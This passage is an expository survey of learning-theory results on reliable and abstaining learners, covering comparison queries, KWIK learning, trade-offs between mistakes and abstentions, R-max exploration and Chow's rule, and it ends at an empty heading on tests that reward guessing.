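With labels alone, a learner may have to query every point in a pool to find a straight boundary in the plane. Kane and colleagues therefore also let it make comparison queries. If the labels record whether a person liked each restaurant, a comparison query asks which of two restaurants she liked more. The true rule gives each input a score and labels it "yes" if the score is positive, and a comparison query reveals which of two inputs has the higher score. For a straight boundary, the score is the distance from the line, with a minus sign on the "no" side.

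Their algorithm for the plane works through a pool in rounds:

1. Draw 30 random points from those whose labels are still open, and query their labels.
2. Use at most 30 comparisons to find the "yes" point and the "no" point closest to the boundary.
3. Draw the convex hull of the "yes" points. Two of its edges meet at the closest "yes" point, *q*. Extend them into a wedge, and label every pool point inside the wedge "yes". Do the same on the "no" side.
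4. Repeat with the remaining points.

The labels in step 3 are certain. Of all the "yes" points in the sample, *q* has the lowest score, so a step from *q* along either edge cannot lower the score. Any point in the wedge is a combination of two such steps, and the score changes linearly, so the point scores at least as high as *q*. In each round, the algorithm has at least a 50% chance of settling at least half of the remaining points. For a pool of a million points, it needs at most about 2,400 queries on average. The method works for any arrangement of the points, even the two arcs, where labels alone gave no coverage.

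Kane and colleagues explain this improvement with the inference dimension. This is the smallest number *k* such that, for any *k* inputs and any true rule, at least one input's label can be inferred from the answers to all queries about the others. For cut-offs it is 3, even without comparisons. When two inputs lie on opposite sides of the cut-off, neither label determines the other, but among any three inputs, two must share a label. If both are "yes", the lower one determines the higher, and if both are "no", the higher one determines the lower. For lines in the plane, the inference dimension is infinite with labels alone and 5 with comparisons.

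A class with inference dimension *k* needs on the order of *k*·log *k*·log *n* queries to label a pool of *n* inputs. The algorithm runs a reliable learner on the pool, then repeatedly reruns it on the inputs where it abstained. If the inference dimension is infinite, then for some distribution any learner needs on the order of 1/ε queries to reach an error rate of ε, so it gains almost nothing from choosing its queries.

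Comparisons are no longer enough in three dimensions. Kane and colleagues place *n* points in space so that one plane puts all of them on the "no" side, while for each point another plane puts that point alone on the "yes" side. They choose the planes so that all of them rank the points in the same order. Every comparison then has the same answer whichever plane is the true one, so the learner must check the points one by one, as with the faulty component.

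Two assumptions about the inputs rule out such arrangements. The first is that each input can be described in at most *B* bits. The number of queries is then proportional to *B*·log *n*, up to smaller factors. For example, with *N* yes-or-no attributes, labels alone can require all 2^*N* queries, but labels and comparisons together need only about *N*² times logarithmic factors. The other assumption is a margin, a minimum distance between every input and the boundary. The number of queries then grows with the number of attributes and with the logarithm of the ratio between the size of the largest input and the margin, so even a tiny margin helps. Neither result requires a particular probability distribution.

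### Linear classifiers with many attributes

Hopkins and colleagues replaced these worst-case conditions with mild assumptions about the distribution. They also measured how many of the labels are needed for reliability itself. Their test case is a linear classifier whose boundary may lie anywhere, with inputs spread uniformly through a ball in *d* dimensions. The table shows how the number of labels grows as ε shrinks, omitting logarithmic factors that multiply a power of ε and factors that depend only on *d*. The multipliers show how each formula changes when ε falls from 1% to 0.1% with *d* = 9.

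| What the learner gets | PAC learner (ε = error rate) | Reliable learner (ε = abstention rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of random inputs | 1/ε (×10) | (1/ε)^((*d*+1)/2) (×100,000) |
| Labels of chosen inputs | at least (1/ε)^((*d*−1)/(*d*+1)) (×6.3) | at least (1/ε)^((*d*−1)/2) (×10,000) |
| Labels and comparisons, random inputs | at least 1/ε (×10) | 1/ε (×10) |
| Labels and comparisons, chosen inputs | log(1/ε) (×1.5) | at most log²(1/ε) (×2.25) |

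The large exponents for reliable learners come from the geometry of the ball. If every label so far is "yes", the learner can be certain only about points inside the convex hull of its examples, because a boundary could still cut off any point outside it. In high dimensions most of a ball's volume lies near its surface, where the hull leaves gaps. Even if the learner chooses its *n* points as well as possible, the hull misses a share of the volume proportional to *n*^(−2/(*d*−1)) in *d* dimensions. In nine dimensions that is *n*^(−1/4), so cutting abstention tenfold takes 10,000 times as many labels. The favourable result for the sphere avoided this problem because a boundary through the centre cannot cut off only a small cap.

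With comparisons, reliability increases the number of labels needed by only a logarithmic factor. But comparisons do little for a PAC learner that cannot choose its inputs. If the true boundary cuts off a small cap, the learner has to wait for an input to land in the cap before any answer can reveal it. The number of labels needed becomes logarithmic only when the learner can both ask for comparisons and choose its inputs.

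The result for reliable learners holds for any distribution that meets two conditions, if necessary after the inputs are shifted, rotated and stretched. First, the chance that an input lies more than *d*·α from the centre is at most a constant divided by α. Second, the chance that an input lies within α of any given boundary is at most a constant times α. Gaussians and uniform distributions over convex bodies satisfy both conditions, as do some distributions with fat tails. The PAC result holds for log-concave distributions, a narrower family that still includes Gaussians, and the learner must know the distribution exactly unless it is centred and equally spread in all directions.

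A reliable learner makes no errors even if its assumptions about the distribution are wrong, because each answer follows logically from labels and comparisons. It may, however, need far more queries.

### Noisy answers and limited memory

A single wrong comparison could make the wedge argument fail. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2020) allows some noise in both labels and comparisons. Under Massart noise, each answer is right with probability at least 1/2 + λ, for some fixed λ > 0. Under the paper's version of Tsybakov noise, that probability may fall toward 1/2 as an input nears the boundary or as two compared inputs become almost equal. The supervisor gives the same answer if the learner repeats a question, as a human expert might, so the learner cannot average out the noise by asking again.

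The algorithm sorts a batch of points using many noisy comparisons. One wrong answer stands out against its neighbours in a sorted list, so the algorithm can extract a smaller set of points whose labels and order are all correct with high probability. It draws conclusions only from that set. Perfect reliability is no longer possible, because an unlucky run of wrong answers could always mislead the learner. Instead, with probability at least 1 − δ, the finished classifier agrees with the best rule on every input it answers. For Massart noise, this guarantee covers classes with a finite inference dimension and linear classifiers over s-concave distributions, a broad family that includes the log-concave distributions and some with fat tails. For Tsybakov noise, it requires a margin or similar conditions on the distribution.

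Labels alone cannot achieve this, even without noise. If inputs fall uniformly on a circle and every queried point is a "yes", a line can still separate any unqueried point from the queried ones, so no finite number of label queries gives useful coverage.

The pool methods also have to store the whole pool. Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2021) give a learner in *Bounded Memory Active Learning through Enriched Queries* that reads inputs from a stream and uses memory whose size does not depend on the target abstention rate. It requires a lossless compression scheme, a stronger form of the version space compression set. From any sample, the scheme must select at most *k* inputs such that the answers about them determine every label that the answers about the full sample would determine. In each round, the learner draws 6*k* inputs whose labels its stored answers do not determine, queries them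 together with the stored inputs, keeps at most *k* and deletes the rest. About log(1/(εδ)) rounds are enough for any distribution.

The scheme exists for lines in the plane with comparison queries, and for rectangles if the supervisor answers an "odd-one-out" query. When an input lies outside the rectangle, the supervisor names one setting that is out of range and says whether it is too high or too low. These answers help with the example of the machine with two settings, where a reliable learner with labels alone had to abstain on half of all inputs forever. Suppose the learner asks about (0.5, 0.5). If the first setting is too high, every point on the line with a first setting of 0.5 or more is unsafe. If the second is too high, every point with a second setting of 0.5 or more is unsafe, which is the other half of the line. Each query halves the part of the line that is still undecided,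 so four queries reduce the abstention rate from 50% to about 3%. The supervisor has to give a reason as well as a verdict, but an expert who can tell that a combination is unsafe will often know why.

A decision tree sorts inputs through a series of threshold questions. In the corresponding query for these trees, the learner asks whether two inputs end up in the same leaf, or final category. If the tree has *s* leaves and the inputs have *d* attributes, the learner needs on the order of *ds*²·log(1/(εδ)) queries and memory proportional to *ds*.

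### A 2% risk target against certainty on every input

A learner with a low error rate on typical inputs may still be wrong on rare ones, and guaranteeing a correct answer on every input seems to require more labels. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, ran an experiment comparing how many labels each goal takes. Each rule has a hidden list of attributes and gives "yes" if an odd number of them are present. With *d* attributes there are 2^*d* rules, but the labels of *d* well-chosen inputs identify the right one. For example, the learner could query inputs with a single attribute each, and every "yes" would identify an attribute on the list.

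Other choices can waste labels. Suppose there are three attributes, and the learner queries the three inputs that have exactly two of them. If the hidden list contains attributes 1 and 2, the answer is "no" for the input with attributes 1 and 2 and "yes" for the other two. A list with only attribute 3 gives the same answers, so the learner can't tell the two rules apart. The third query was redundant because the first two answers determined the third.

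Lu used 8, 12 and 16 attributes, with 200 tasks for each number of attributes and each mix of inputs. Most inputs came from a random subspace containing a quarter of all combinations, and the remaining share ρ came from the full range. Two learners stopped when they could certify every input. A third tested its current rule on batches of 252 fresh labels and stopped after a batch without errors, which certifies an error rate of at most 2% with 95% confidence. A fourth stopped when its predictions no longer changed.

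| When the learner stops | Runs that stopped, ρ = 10% | Average labels | Runs that stopped, ρ = 1% | Average labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A batch of 252 labels shows no error | 88% | 1,033 | 91% | 953 |
| Random labels settle every input | 76% | 29 | 5% | 47 |
| Chosen labels settle every input | 100% | 12 | 100% | 12 |
| Predictions stop changing | 99.8% | 27 | 100% | 24 |

A learner that chose its inputs became certain on every input with about one-eightieth of the labels that the 2% target took. Stopping when predictions settled took few labels but was unsafe. At ρ = 10%, 32% of runs ended with an error rate above 2%. The batch test never let a learner stop with an error rate above the target, but it takes more labels than a 2% target requires because, as Lu points out, it discards its test labels instead of learning from them. The PAC formula needs no separate test and gives 566 random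 labels for the 4,096 rules over 12 attributes, which is still far more than 12 labels.

The learner with random labels seldom finished at ρ = 1% because it requested a label for every input it saw and was limited to 4*d* labels. Once it has learned everything about the frequent subspace, it still needs two informative labels, and finding them takes about 333 further inputs on average. CAL would need to see just as many inputs but would request only *d* labels in total, since each label from the region of disagreement adds new information in this class.

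Lu also found that the order of the queries affects how much the learner can answer before it finishes. In a second experiment with 12 attributes, the frequent inputs changed partway through. A learner that kept its old query order could certify 9% of inputs on average over its 12 queries, while one that kept revising the order could certify 50%. A learner that chose each query greedily to suit the current inputs did better still, with less computation.

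The learner needed few labels to become certain in these experiments because it knew the exact family of rules, got answers without noise and could ask about any input. Lu proves that no general procedure can take an arbitrary family of programs and find a finite set of queries guaranteed to tell them apart, so someone has to supply that knowledge. The structure of the class matters just as much. For the 1,000 components with one fault, a learner meets a 2% risk target with no labels by always answering "no", but it may need 999 labels to be certain about every component.

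## When the inputs come in the worst possible order

A learner that receives random inputs, or picks its own, soon gets labels close to the boundary of the true rule. If an adversary picks the inputs, a reliable learner may have to abstain far more often, even if it sees the same inputs in a different order. Suppose a cut-off problem has 1,000 possible temperatures and the component fails (a "yes") at the upper 500. If each temperature comes up once, in random order, the learner abstains about 14 times on average, because it abstains only on a "no" above every earlier "no" or a "yes" below every earlier "yes". An adversary can present the "no" temperatures from the lowest upwards and then the "yes" temperatures from the highest downwards. Every input then falls in the region of disagreement, so the learner abstains all 1,000 times.

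The worst case matters when a learner's own behaviour affects which inputs it gets, even though few environments are adversarial. Li and colleagues were interested in agents that explore. Where such an agent goes next depends on what it has learned so far, so its inputs do not come from one fixed distribution. A guarantee that holds for every sequence of inputs covers this situation without a model of how the inputs arise.

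### The KWIK protocol

In their "knows what it knows" (KWIK) model, the learner and the environment both know the hypothesis class, an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. The environment picks a true rule from the class, possibly the least favourable one. Each round then has four steps:

1. The environment presents any input, whatever has happened before.
2. The learner outputs a prediction or ⊥.
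3. If it predicts, the prediction must lie within ε of the right output. One worse prediction makes the whole run a failure.
4. If it outputs ⊥, it observes the right output, possibly with noise.

A run may fail with probability at most δ. The learner must output ⊥ fewer times than a fixed limit, the KWIK bound, however long the run lasts. Ideally this bound grows only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem. For yes-or-no rules without noise, ε and δ are not needed, and every prediction must be correct.

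A learner that meets this standard can also serve as an ordinary online learner if it guesses wherever it would have output ⊥. It then makes at most as many mistakes as its KWIK bound allows abstentions. Converting an ordinary online learner into a KWIK learner can require far more abstentions than the original learner's mistake bound. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) explains that if the learner saw the label in every round, KWIK would be the case where a mistake carries an infinite penalty and an abstention carries a finite one.

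### Three paths with unknown costs

Li and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that travels repeatedly from a start to a goal and tries to find the lowest-cost path of three. The agent is given three features for each section of a path. The cost of a section is a weighted sum of its features, but the agent is not given the weights, which are [1, 2, 0]. A section with features [1, 1, 1] therefore has a cost of 1 + 2 + 0 = 3.

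| Path | Sections | True cost | Cost with weights [1, 1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | four [1, 1, 1], two [0, 0, 1] | 12 | 14 |
| Middle | four [1, 1, 1], one [1, 0, 0] | 13 | 13 |
| Bottom | four [1, 1, 1], one [0, 1, 1], one [0, 0, 0] | 14 | 14 |

The paper first gives the cost of the bottom path as 15, but the path's sections add up to 14, the figure the paper uses in its later calculation.

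Suppose the agent first takes the middle path because it has the fewest sections. It observes a cost of 3 four times and a cost of 1 once. An ordinary learner might choose the weights [1, 1, 1], which fit these observations perfectly. With those weights, the middle path has the lowest estimated cost, so the agent takes it forever and never collects the data that would correct its mistake.

A KWIK learner works out which costs its observations determine. The features [0, 1, 1] equal [1, 1, 1] minus [1, 0, 0], so that section must cost 3 − 1 = 2 whatever the weights are. The bottom path therefore costs 14, and the agent can rule it out without trying it. But no linear combination of the observed feature vectors gives [0, 0, 1], so the learner outputs ⊥ for its cost. The agent provisionally assumes that this cost is zero, which makes the top path look cheapest, so it takes that path. It finds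 that these sections do cost nothing and can now solve for all three weights. With *d* features, the agent takes a path that isn't the cheapest at most *d* times, because each such trip adds a feature vector that is not a linear combination of the earlier ones.

### Learners with small KWIK bounds

The reliable learner described earlier, which answers exactly when all hypotheses in its version space agree, also works here for any finite class without noise. Li and colleagues call it the enumeration algorithm. Each time it abstains, it receives a label that eliminates at least one hypothesis but never the true one, so it abstains at most |H| − 1 times. A learner can also memorise labels and abstain once for each possible input.

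Whether memorisation or enumeration needs fewer abstentions depends on the problem. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a bar has *n* regular guests. One of them, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another guest, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict whether a given group will fight, without knowing who the two are. With 20 guests, there are 2²⁰ possible groups, so memorisation could take about a million abstentions. There are only 20 × 19 = 380 ways to choose an instigator and a peacemaker, so enumeration takes at most 379. For *n* guests, the bounds are about 2^*n* for memorisation and *n*² for enumeration.

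Infinite classes can have small bounds too, if each label carries enough information. Suppose the true rule gives the distance from each input, a point in the plane, to one unknown point. The first label places the unknown point on a circle around the first input. A second label gives another circle, and the two circles cross in at most two places. If the adversary then presents inputs on the line through the first two, the learner can answer, because both remaining candidates are equally far from any point on that line. The learner must abstain on the first input off that line, but its label identifies the unknown point, so the learner abstains at most three times.

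Noise increases these numbers considerably. Suppose the learner has to state the probability that a biased coin lands heads. If it could observe the probability directly, one ⊥ would be enough. But it sees only single flips, so it outputs ⊥ until their average is reliable, which takes at most (1/(2ε²))·ln(2/δ) flips. For an accuracy of ε = 5 percentage points and δ = 5%, that is 738 flips.

When the costs in a problem like the three-path one are noisy, the KWIK bound rises from *d* to Õ(*d*³/ε⁴), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of features multiplies this bound by about 8, and halving ε multiplies it by about 16. Strehl and Littman's 2008 learner fits the weights by least squares. It answers only if it has seen enough similar inputs and those inputs suit a least-squares estimate at the new input.

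Li and colleagues also show how to combine simple learners into learners for more complicated problems. If the true rule may belong to any of several classes, a "union" algorithm runs one learner per class. It abstains if any learner abstains or if two disagree, and it drops every learner that the label proves wrong. Suppose the rule on a line of numbers is either the distance from an unknown point or a straight-line function, and the observed outputs are 2 for the input 2 and 4 for the input 8. If the rule is a distance, the unknown point must be 4, so the distance learner predicts 3 for the input 1. The straight-line learner predicts 5/3. The union algorithm therefore abstains once more, observes a 3 and drops the straight-line learner. Without noise, a union of *k* classes adds at most *k* − 1 abstentions to the sum of the individual bounds.

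### The price of never being wrong

An adversary can choose inputs whose yes-or-no labels reveal very little. Suppose again that a diagnosis requires every symptom on an unknown list, and that the list contains all 20 possible symptoms. The adversary presents one patient with each combination of symptoms, starting with those who have the fewest. Each time, the rule that requires exactly this patient's symptoms still fits all the earlier labels, because no earlier patient had all of them, so the learner has to abstain. It abstains on every combination except the full one, or 1,048,575 times. If the adversary had started with the 20 patients who lack exactly one symptom, their labels would have proved that each symptom is required, and the learner would have abstained only 20 times.

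An ordinary learner can guess "no" whenever it is unsure. It is then wrong only about patients who have the condition, and each of these mistakes shows that the symptoms the patient lacks are not required. Li and colleagues find that learning such conjunctions takes *n* + 1 mistakes with guessing (21 for 20 symptoms) and at least on the order of 2^(*n*/2) abstentions without it. When the inputs come in order from smallest to largest, the number of abstentions can reach 2^*n* − 1, the most that enumeration ever needs.

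Cut-offs show a similar gap. There are 1,001 possible positions for a cut-off among 1,000 temperatures, including below and above them all. An adversary can force a reliable learner to abstain 1,000 times, while a learner that follows the majority of its version space makes at most nine mistakes. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, show that an adversary can force |H| − 1 abstentions if every group of two or more hypotheses has an input on which exactly one member differs from the rest. Cut-offs meet this condition because the lowest temperature still in doubt is such an input. If a cut-off can be any real number, the adversary can force abstentions forever.

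### Allowing a few mistakes

Sayedi and colleagues relax the KWIK standard by letting the learner make up to *k* mistakes per run. The learner sees the right label after every round, even if it answered. Setting *k* = 0 gives the KWIK problem for yes-or-no rules. If *k* is at least log₂|H|, the learner can follow the majority and never abstain.

Allowing the learner one mistake can greatly reduce the number of abstentions. Suppose there are 10,000 hypotheses. For each input, the learner counts how many of the surviving hypotheses give each answer. If fewer than 100 give the minority answer, the learner gives the majority answer. Otherwise it abstains. Each abstention removes at least 100 hypotheses, whichever label is right, so the learner can abstain at most 100 times before its mistake. The mistake rules out the whole majority and leaves at most 99 hypotheses. The learner then switches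 to enumeration, which takes at most 98 more abstentions. The total is below 200, whereas a learner that may not make any mistakes could need 9,999. For a class H of any size, a threshold of √|H| gives at most 2√|H| abstentions.

The threshold of 100 can be improved a little, because the learner can tolerate a larger minority early in the run than late. If it starts with a threshold of about 140 and lowers it by one after each abstention, the abstentions remove at least about 140 + 139 + … + 1 hypotheses, which is nearly all of the 10,000. This reduces the bound to about √(2|H|), or 141.

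Sayedi and colleagues point out that the same calculation solves a well-known puzzle, in which someone wants to find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With only one egg, she has to try the floors in order from the bottom, because once the egg breaks she can't test any more floors. With two eggs, she can skip floors with the first and, when it breaks, use the second to check the floors she skipped. For *n* floors, the two-egg search takes about √(2*n*) drops. The one-egg search corresponds to a learner that is allowed no mistakes, and each extra egg to one allowed mistake.

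A learner allowed *k* mistakes starts with a threshold of |H|^(*k*/(*k*+1)) and recalculates it after each mistake. It can abstain at most |H|^(1/(*k*+1)) times before the first mistake, and the same limit applies to the stage that follows each mistake. There are *k* + 1 stages, so it abstains at most (*k* + 1)·|H|^(1/(*k*+1)) times in total.

This learner has to count hypotheses, which is impractical when there are exponentially many. Sayedi and colleagues therefore also give faster algorithms for particular classes. One applies to a machine that fails if at least one of its critical parts is broken, where the learner doesn't know which of the *n* parts are critical. It sorts the parts into critical, harmless and undecided ones, and for each set of broken parts it proceeds as follows:

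- If the set includes a part that it knows to be critical, it answers "fails".
- If it knows all the broken parts to be harmless, it answers "works".
- If no broken part is known to be critical and exactly one is undecided, it abstains, and the label settles the status of that part.
- If no broken part is known to be critical and two or more are undecided, it answers "fails". If this is wrong, all the broken parts must be harmless.

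Each abstention settles one part and each mistake settles at least two, so a learner that makes *M* mistakes abstains at most *n* − 2*M* times. With 100 parts, it makes at most 50 mistakes, and if it makes 20, it abstains at most 60 times. The best ordinary learner may make 100 mistakes. The new algorithm therefore has a lower worst-case total penalty whenever the penalty for an abstention is smaller than for a mistake. For linear classifiers with a margin, Sayedi and colleagues use sampling instead of counting. Their learner draws random classifiers from those that fit the labels so far and answers if almost all agree.

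### The extended Littlestone dimension

The bounds of Sayedi and colleagues depend only on the number of hypotheses, and classes of the same size can differ greatly. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, give an exact measure for each class. For a version space *V* and a remaining allowance of *k* mistakes, E(*V*, *k*) is the largest number of rounds in which an adversary can force the learner to err or abstain. Let *V*(*x*, *y*) be the hypotheses in *V* that give input *x* the label *y*, and let *y*′ be the opposite label. For finite classes, three rules determine the measure:

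- If *V* contains a single hypothesis, E(*V*, *k*) = 0.
- If *k* = 0 and *V* has more than one hypothesis, E(*V*, 0) = 1 + max E(*V*(*x*, *y*), 0).
- If *k* ≥ 1 and *V* has more than one hypothesis, E(*V*, *k*) = 1 + max min{E(*V*(*x*, *y*), *k* − 1), E(*V*(*x*, *y*′), *k*)}.

Each maximum runs over both labels and all inputs in the region of disagreement. In the last rule, the adversary picks an input and a label *y*. If the learner answers *y*′, the adversary reveals *y* and the learner has one fewer mistake left. If the learner abstains, the adversary reveals *y*′ and the number of mistakes left stays the same. The rule takes the minimum because the learner chooses the better of these options. The learner could also answer *y* and have the adversary reveal *y*′, but that is never better for it than abstaining.

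Suppose there are three temperatures and four possible cut-offs. A learner that may not err can be forced to abstain three times, because the adversary can start with the lowest temperature and eliminate one cut-off at a time. A learner that may err once can answer "no" at the lowest temperature, since three of the four cut-offs give that answer and a mistake would leave only one. The adversary does better to start with the middle temperature, where either label leaves two cut-offs. Those allow one more round, for a total of two.

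Zhang and Chaudhuri's learner calculates what each possible response would lead to and chooses the one with the smallest worst-case total. They prove that no deterministic learner can guarantee a smaller one. The calculation may involve an enormous number of version spaces, so the result is more useful as a benchmark than as a practical method.

They also show that E(H, *k*) is at most the largest *t* for which C(*t*, 0) + C(*t*, 1) + … + C(*t*, *k* + 1) ≤ |H|, where C(*t*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* items out of *t*. For cut-offs, this limit is exact. Cut-offs are thus as hard as a class of their size can be for a learner that faces an adversary, although their VC dimension is 1. With 10,000 hypotheses, the bounds are:

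| Mistakes allowed | Abstentions, earlier bound for any class | Mistakes plus abstentions, exact for cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| 1 | 200 | 140 |
| 2 | 64 | 39 |
| 3 | 40 | 22 |
| 4 | 31 | 17 |

Most of the benefit comes from permitting the first two or three mistakes. With 13 or more permitted mistakes, the total stays at 13, the ordinary Littlestone dimension of the class.

Some infinite classes allow no gradual trade between mistakes and abstentions. Suppose an endless supply of components contains at most three faulty ones. A learner that may err three times can answer "fine" every time and never abstain. If it may err only twice, the adversary can force it to keep abstaining forever, because after two mistakes any new component could be the third faulty one.

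Exceptions to the rule have a similar effect. Zhang and Chaudhuri consider labels that follow some hypothesis in the class except on at most *l* inputs. Even if the class has only one hypothesis, a single possible exception makes the KWIK standard impossible to meet, because the learner can't rule out that the next new input is the exception. For some finite classes, abstentions can't be limited unless the learner may make at least *l* mistakes. If it may make *k* mistakes, with *k* at least *l*, a total of *e*·(*k* + 1)·|H|^(1/(*k*+1−*l*)) mistakes and abstentions is enough for any finite class H. With 10,000 hypotheses, one exception and two permitted mistakes, that total is 815.

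Li and colleagues asked in 2008 whether some "dimension" of a class determines its KWIK bound. For yes-or-no rules without noise, E(H, 0) is such a dimension. In 2025, *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* still used the extended Littlestone dimension to describe the trade-off between mistakes and abstentions.

Russo and Van Roy introduced a related measure, the eluder dimension, which also covers rules with numerical outputs. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (2021) describes it informally as the longest sequence of adversarially chosen points that a learner must observe before it can estimate the output everywhere else. For yes-or-no rules, each point in the sequence needs a hypothesis that agrees with the true rule on all earlier points and differs from it on this one. A reliable learner must abstain under exactly these conditions. The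 star number adds one requirement, that the hypothesis also agree with the true rule on all later points, so the order makes no difference. Cut-offs have a star number of 2, but with 1,000 temperatures their eluder dimension is 1,000.

A full adversary can force endless abstentions for some classes, so recent work weakens it. Goel and colleagues let the adversary insert inputs into an otherwise random stream, but do not count abstentions on the inserted ones. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) proves that if the class has finite VC dimension and the adversary fixes its insertions in advance, a learner can keep both mistakes and wrongful abstentions from growing as fast as the number of rounds. The learner still has to trade one kind of error for the other, and Montasser notes that for some classes with VC dimension 1, every algorithm must make on the order of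 √*T* mistakes or √*T* wrongful abstentions in *T* rounds (√*T* is 1,000 when *T* is a million).

### R-max and the attraction of the unknown

Li and colleagues' main example of an exploration algorithm for Markov decision processes is R-max, which Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002. An R-max agent estimates how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. It treats an action as unknown in a given state until it has tried the action there often enough. When it plans, it assumes that every unknown action leads to an imaginary state that gives the highest possible reward from then on.

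If the agent's best plan uses only actions it knows, that plan is close to the best possible, because the estimates are accurate and the imaginary rewards can only have made the alternatives look too good. If the plan leads to an unknown action, the agent soon gets a new observation, and the KWIK bound limits how many of these it needs. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison (2011), in *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, summarise the general result that an agent able to learn an environment's transitions and rewards to the KWIK standard will, with high probability, take only a polynomial number of clearly suboptimal steps.

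For example, with 10 states and 4 actions, there are 400 transition probabilities to learn, and each can be estimated like the bias of a coin. For all 400 estimates to be within 5 percentage points, with a total failure probability of 5%, each needs 1,937 observations. Trying an action once in a state gives an observation for all ten possible next states, so 1,937 trials of each of the 40 state-action pairs, or about 77,500 trials in total, are enough.

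Conjunctions are hard to learn here as well. Walsh and colleagues give the example of a combination lock with *n* switches that opens at only one setting. An agent on its own may have to try 2^*n* settings, but a teacher can demonstrate the right one in a single attempt. In their scheme, the agent explores by itself what it can learn efficiently and announces how much reward it expects. The teacher gives a demonstration only if the teacher would earn clearly more than that.

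The basic R-max agent has no supervisor and gets its labels by trying actions. This works well in a maze or a game, but it's dangerous wherever a single trial can do lasting harm. Suppose an R-max agent controls the vessel that cracks above an unknown temperature. The agent assumes that every untried temperature earns the maximum reward, so it heats the vessel until it cracks. The theoretical guarantee still holds, because it compares the agent with the best policy from its current state, and no policy earns much once the vessel has cracked.

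A teacher like the one Walsh and colleagues describe would not prevent this either. It deliberately lets an over-confident agent, such as one that expects the maximum reward from an untried temperature, learn from its own mistakes. The agent could instead assume that untried actions fail, but Walsh and colleagues note that an agent working alone would then never explore unfamiliar areas.

The guarantee also requires the class of models to contain the true model of the environment. *Agnostic KWIK Learning and Efficient Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) relaxes this requirement by letting the best available model be wrong by a limited amount. An efficient learner for this setting still gives an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm, but learning may be far slower, even in simple problems. According to *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*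 (2021), the learner's answers can be off by about twice the error of the best model. The same paper criticizes KWIK for treating abstention as a short-term measure, when in some applications it makes sense to keep abstaining on certain inputs indefinitely.

### Predicting a person's answers

Arbital's *Reliable prediction*, an article on AI alignment, proposes KWIK learning for situations where a single wrong prediction could be catastrophic and new inputs may not resemble the training data. In its setting, a powerful but not especially reliable system predicts how a human would answer yes-or-no questions. The system should give its prediction when that prediction can be trusted and otherwise ask the human.

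The article describes a learner that consults 100 experts, at least one of whom predicts well. If all the experts with a good record so far give nearly the same probability, the learner outputs one of their predictions. Otherwise, it asks the human and updates the experts' records. Active learning could also reduce the number of questions, but a learner that selects the most informative ones may ask "weird" questions. A KWIK learner asks only questions that have come up.

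If the experts gave definite answers and one of them was always right, this would be the enumeration algorithm, and the human would answer at most 99 questions. When the experts give probabilities, the human has to answer many more, because a single "yes" is only weak evidence that 70% was a better prediction than 50%. Li and colleagues' method for two such experts compares their total squared errors on the questions where their predictions clearly differ. With an accuracy of 10 percentage points and δ = 5%, it may need answers to about 3,300 of these questions.

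According to Arbital, KWIK-learnability is hard to show for anything richer than "a small finite set of experts or a class of linear predictors". The result for conjunctions explains much of the difficulty. A class that contains all conjunctions needs at least as many abstentions as the conjunctions alone, since extra hypotheses can only add disagreement. Decision trees, neural networks and linear classifiers can all represent every conjunction. Linear predictors avoid the problem because each label gives the weighted sum itself, which reveals much more about the weights than whether the sum exceeds a threshold.

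Allowing a few mistakes, as Sayedi and colleagues do, would reduce the number of questions. If a diagnosis may require any combination of 40 symptoms, a learner that may never err can have to abstain about 1.1 trillion times. Allowing three mistakes lowers the bound to 4,096 abstentions. But the proposal is meant for cases where even one mistake may be too many.

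## Noisy labels and a permitted rate of error

A learner can be unsure of a label for two reasons, and more labels help with only one of them. Suppose the component fails above an unknown temperature, and the learner has seen a "no" at 0.3 and a "yes" at 0.7. The learner does not know the label at 0.5, but one query there reveals it. Now suppose that components vary, so that half fail at 0.5 and half survive. After a thousand labels from that temperature, the learner knows the failure rate quite precisely but still cannot predict whether the next component will fail. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses the standard names, epistemic uncertainty for what a model does not know and aleatoric uncertainty for ambiguity in the problem itself.

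Labels close to a coin flip can also require many queries. If 51% of components fail at some temperature, the learner needs about 6,800 labels from that temperature before their majority has a 95% chance of matching the more common outcome. Predicting that outcome instead of the other lowers the error rate there only from 51% to 49%. Zero-error learning is impossible here because even someone who knows every failure rate cannot be sure of the next label. Theorists therefore assign a penalty to each error or limit how often the learner may be wrong.

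### Chow's rule

Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and *c* for abstaining. If the most likely label has probability *p*, answering with it has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*, so the learner should abstain exactly when 1 − *p* is greater than *c*. Chow published this rule in 1970. With *c* = 0.1, the learner answers only if it is at least 90% sure. With two possible labels, the more likely one is wrong at most 50% of the time, so abstaining never lowers the expected penalty if *c* is 0.5 or more.

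Exam marking can enforce the same rule. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A candidate who is right with probability *p* expects *p* − (1 − *p*)·*t*/(1 − *t*) points from answering, which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. Subtracting each score from 1 and multiplying by 1 − *t* gives losses of 0 for a right answer, 1 − *t* for "I don't know" and 1 for a wrong answer, so this is Chow's rule with *c* = 1 − *t*.

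| Answer only if more confident than | Points lost for a wrong answer | Price of abstaining in Chow's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.1 |

The rule is only as good as the learner's probability estimates. An overconfident learner will answer too often, whatever the penalty for abstaining.

### Tests that reward guessing

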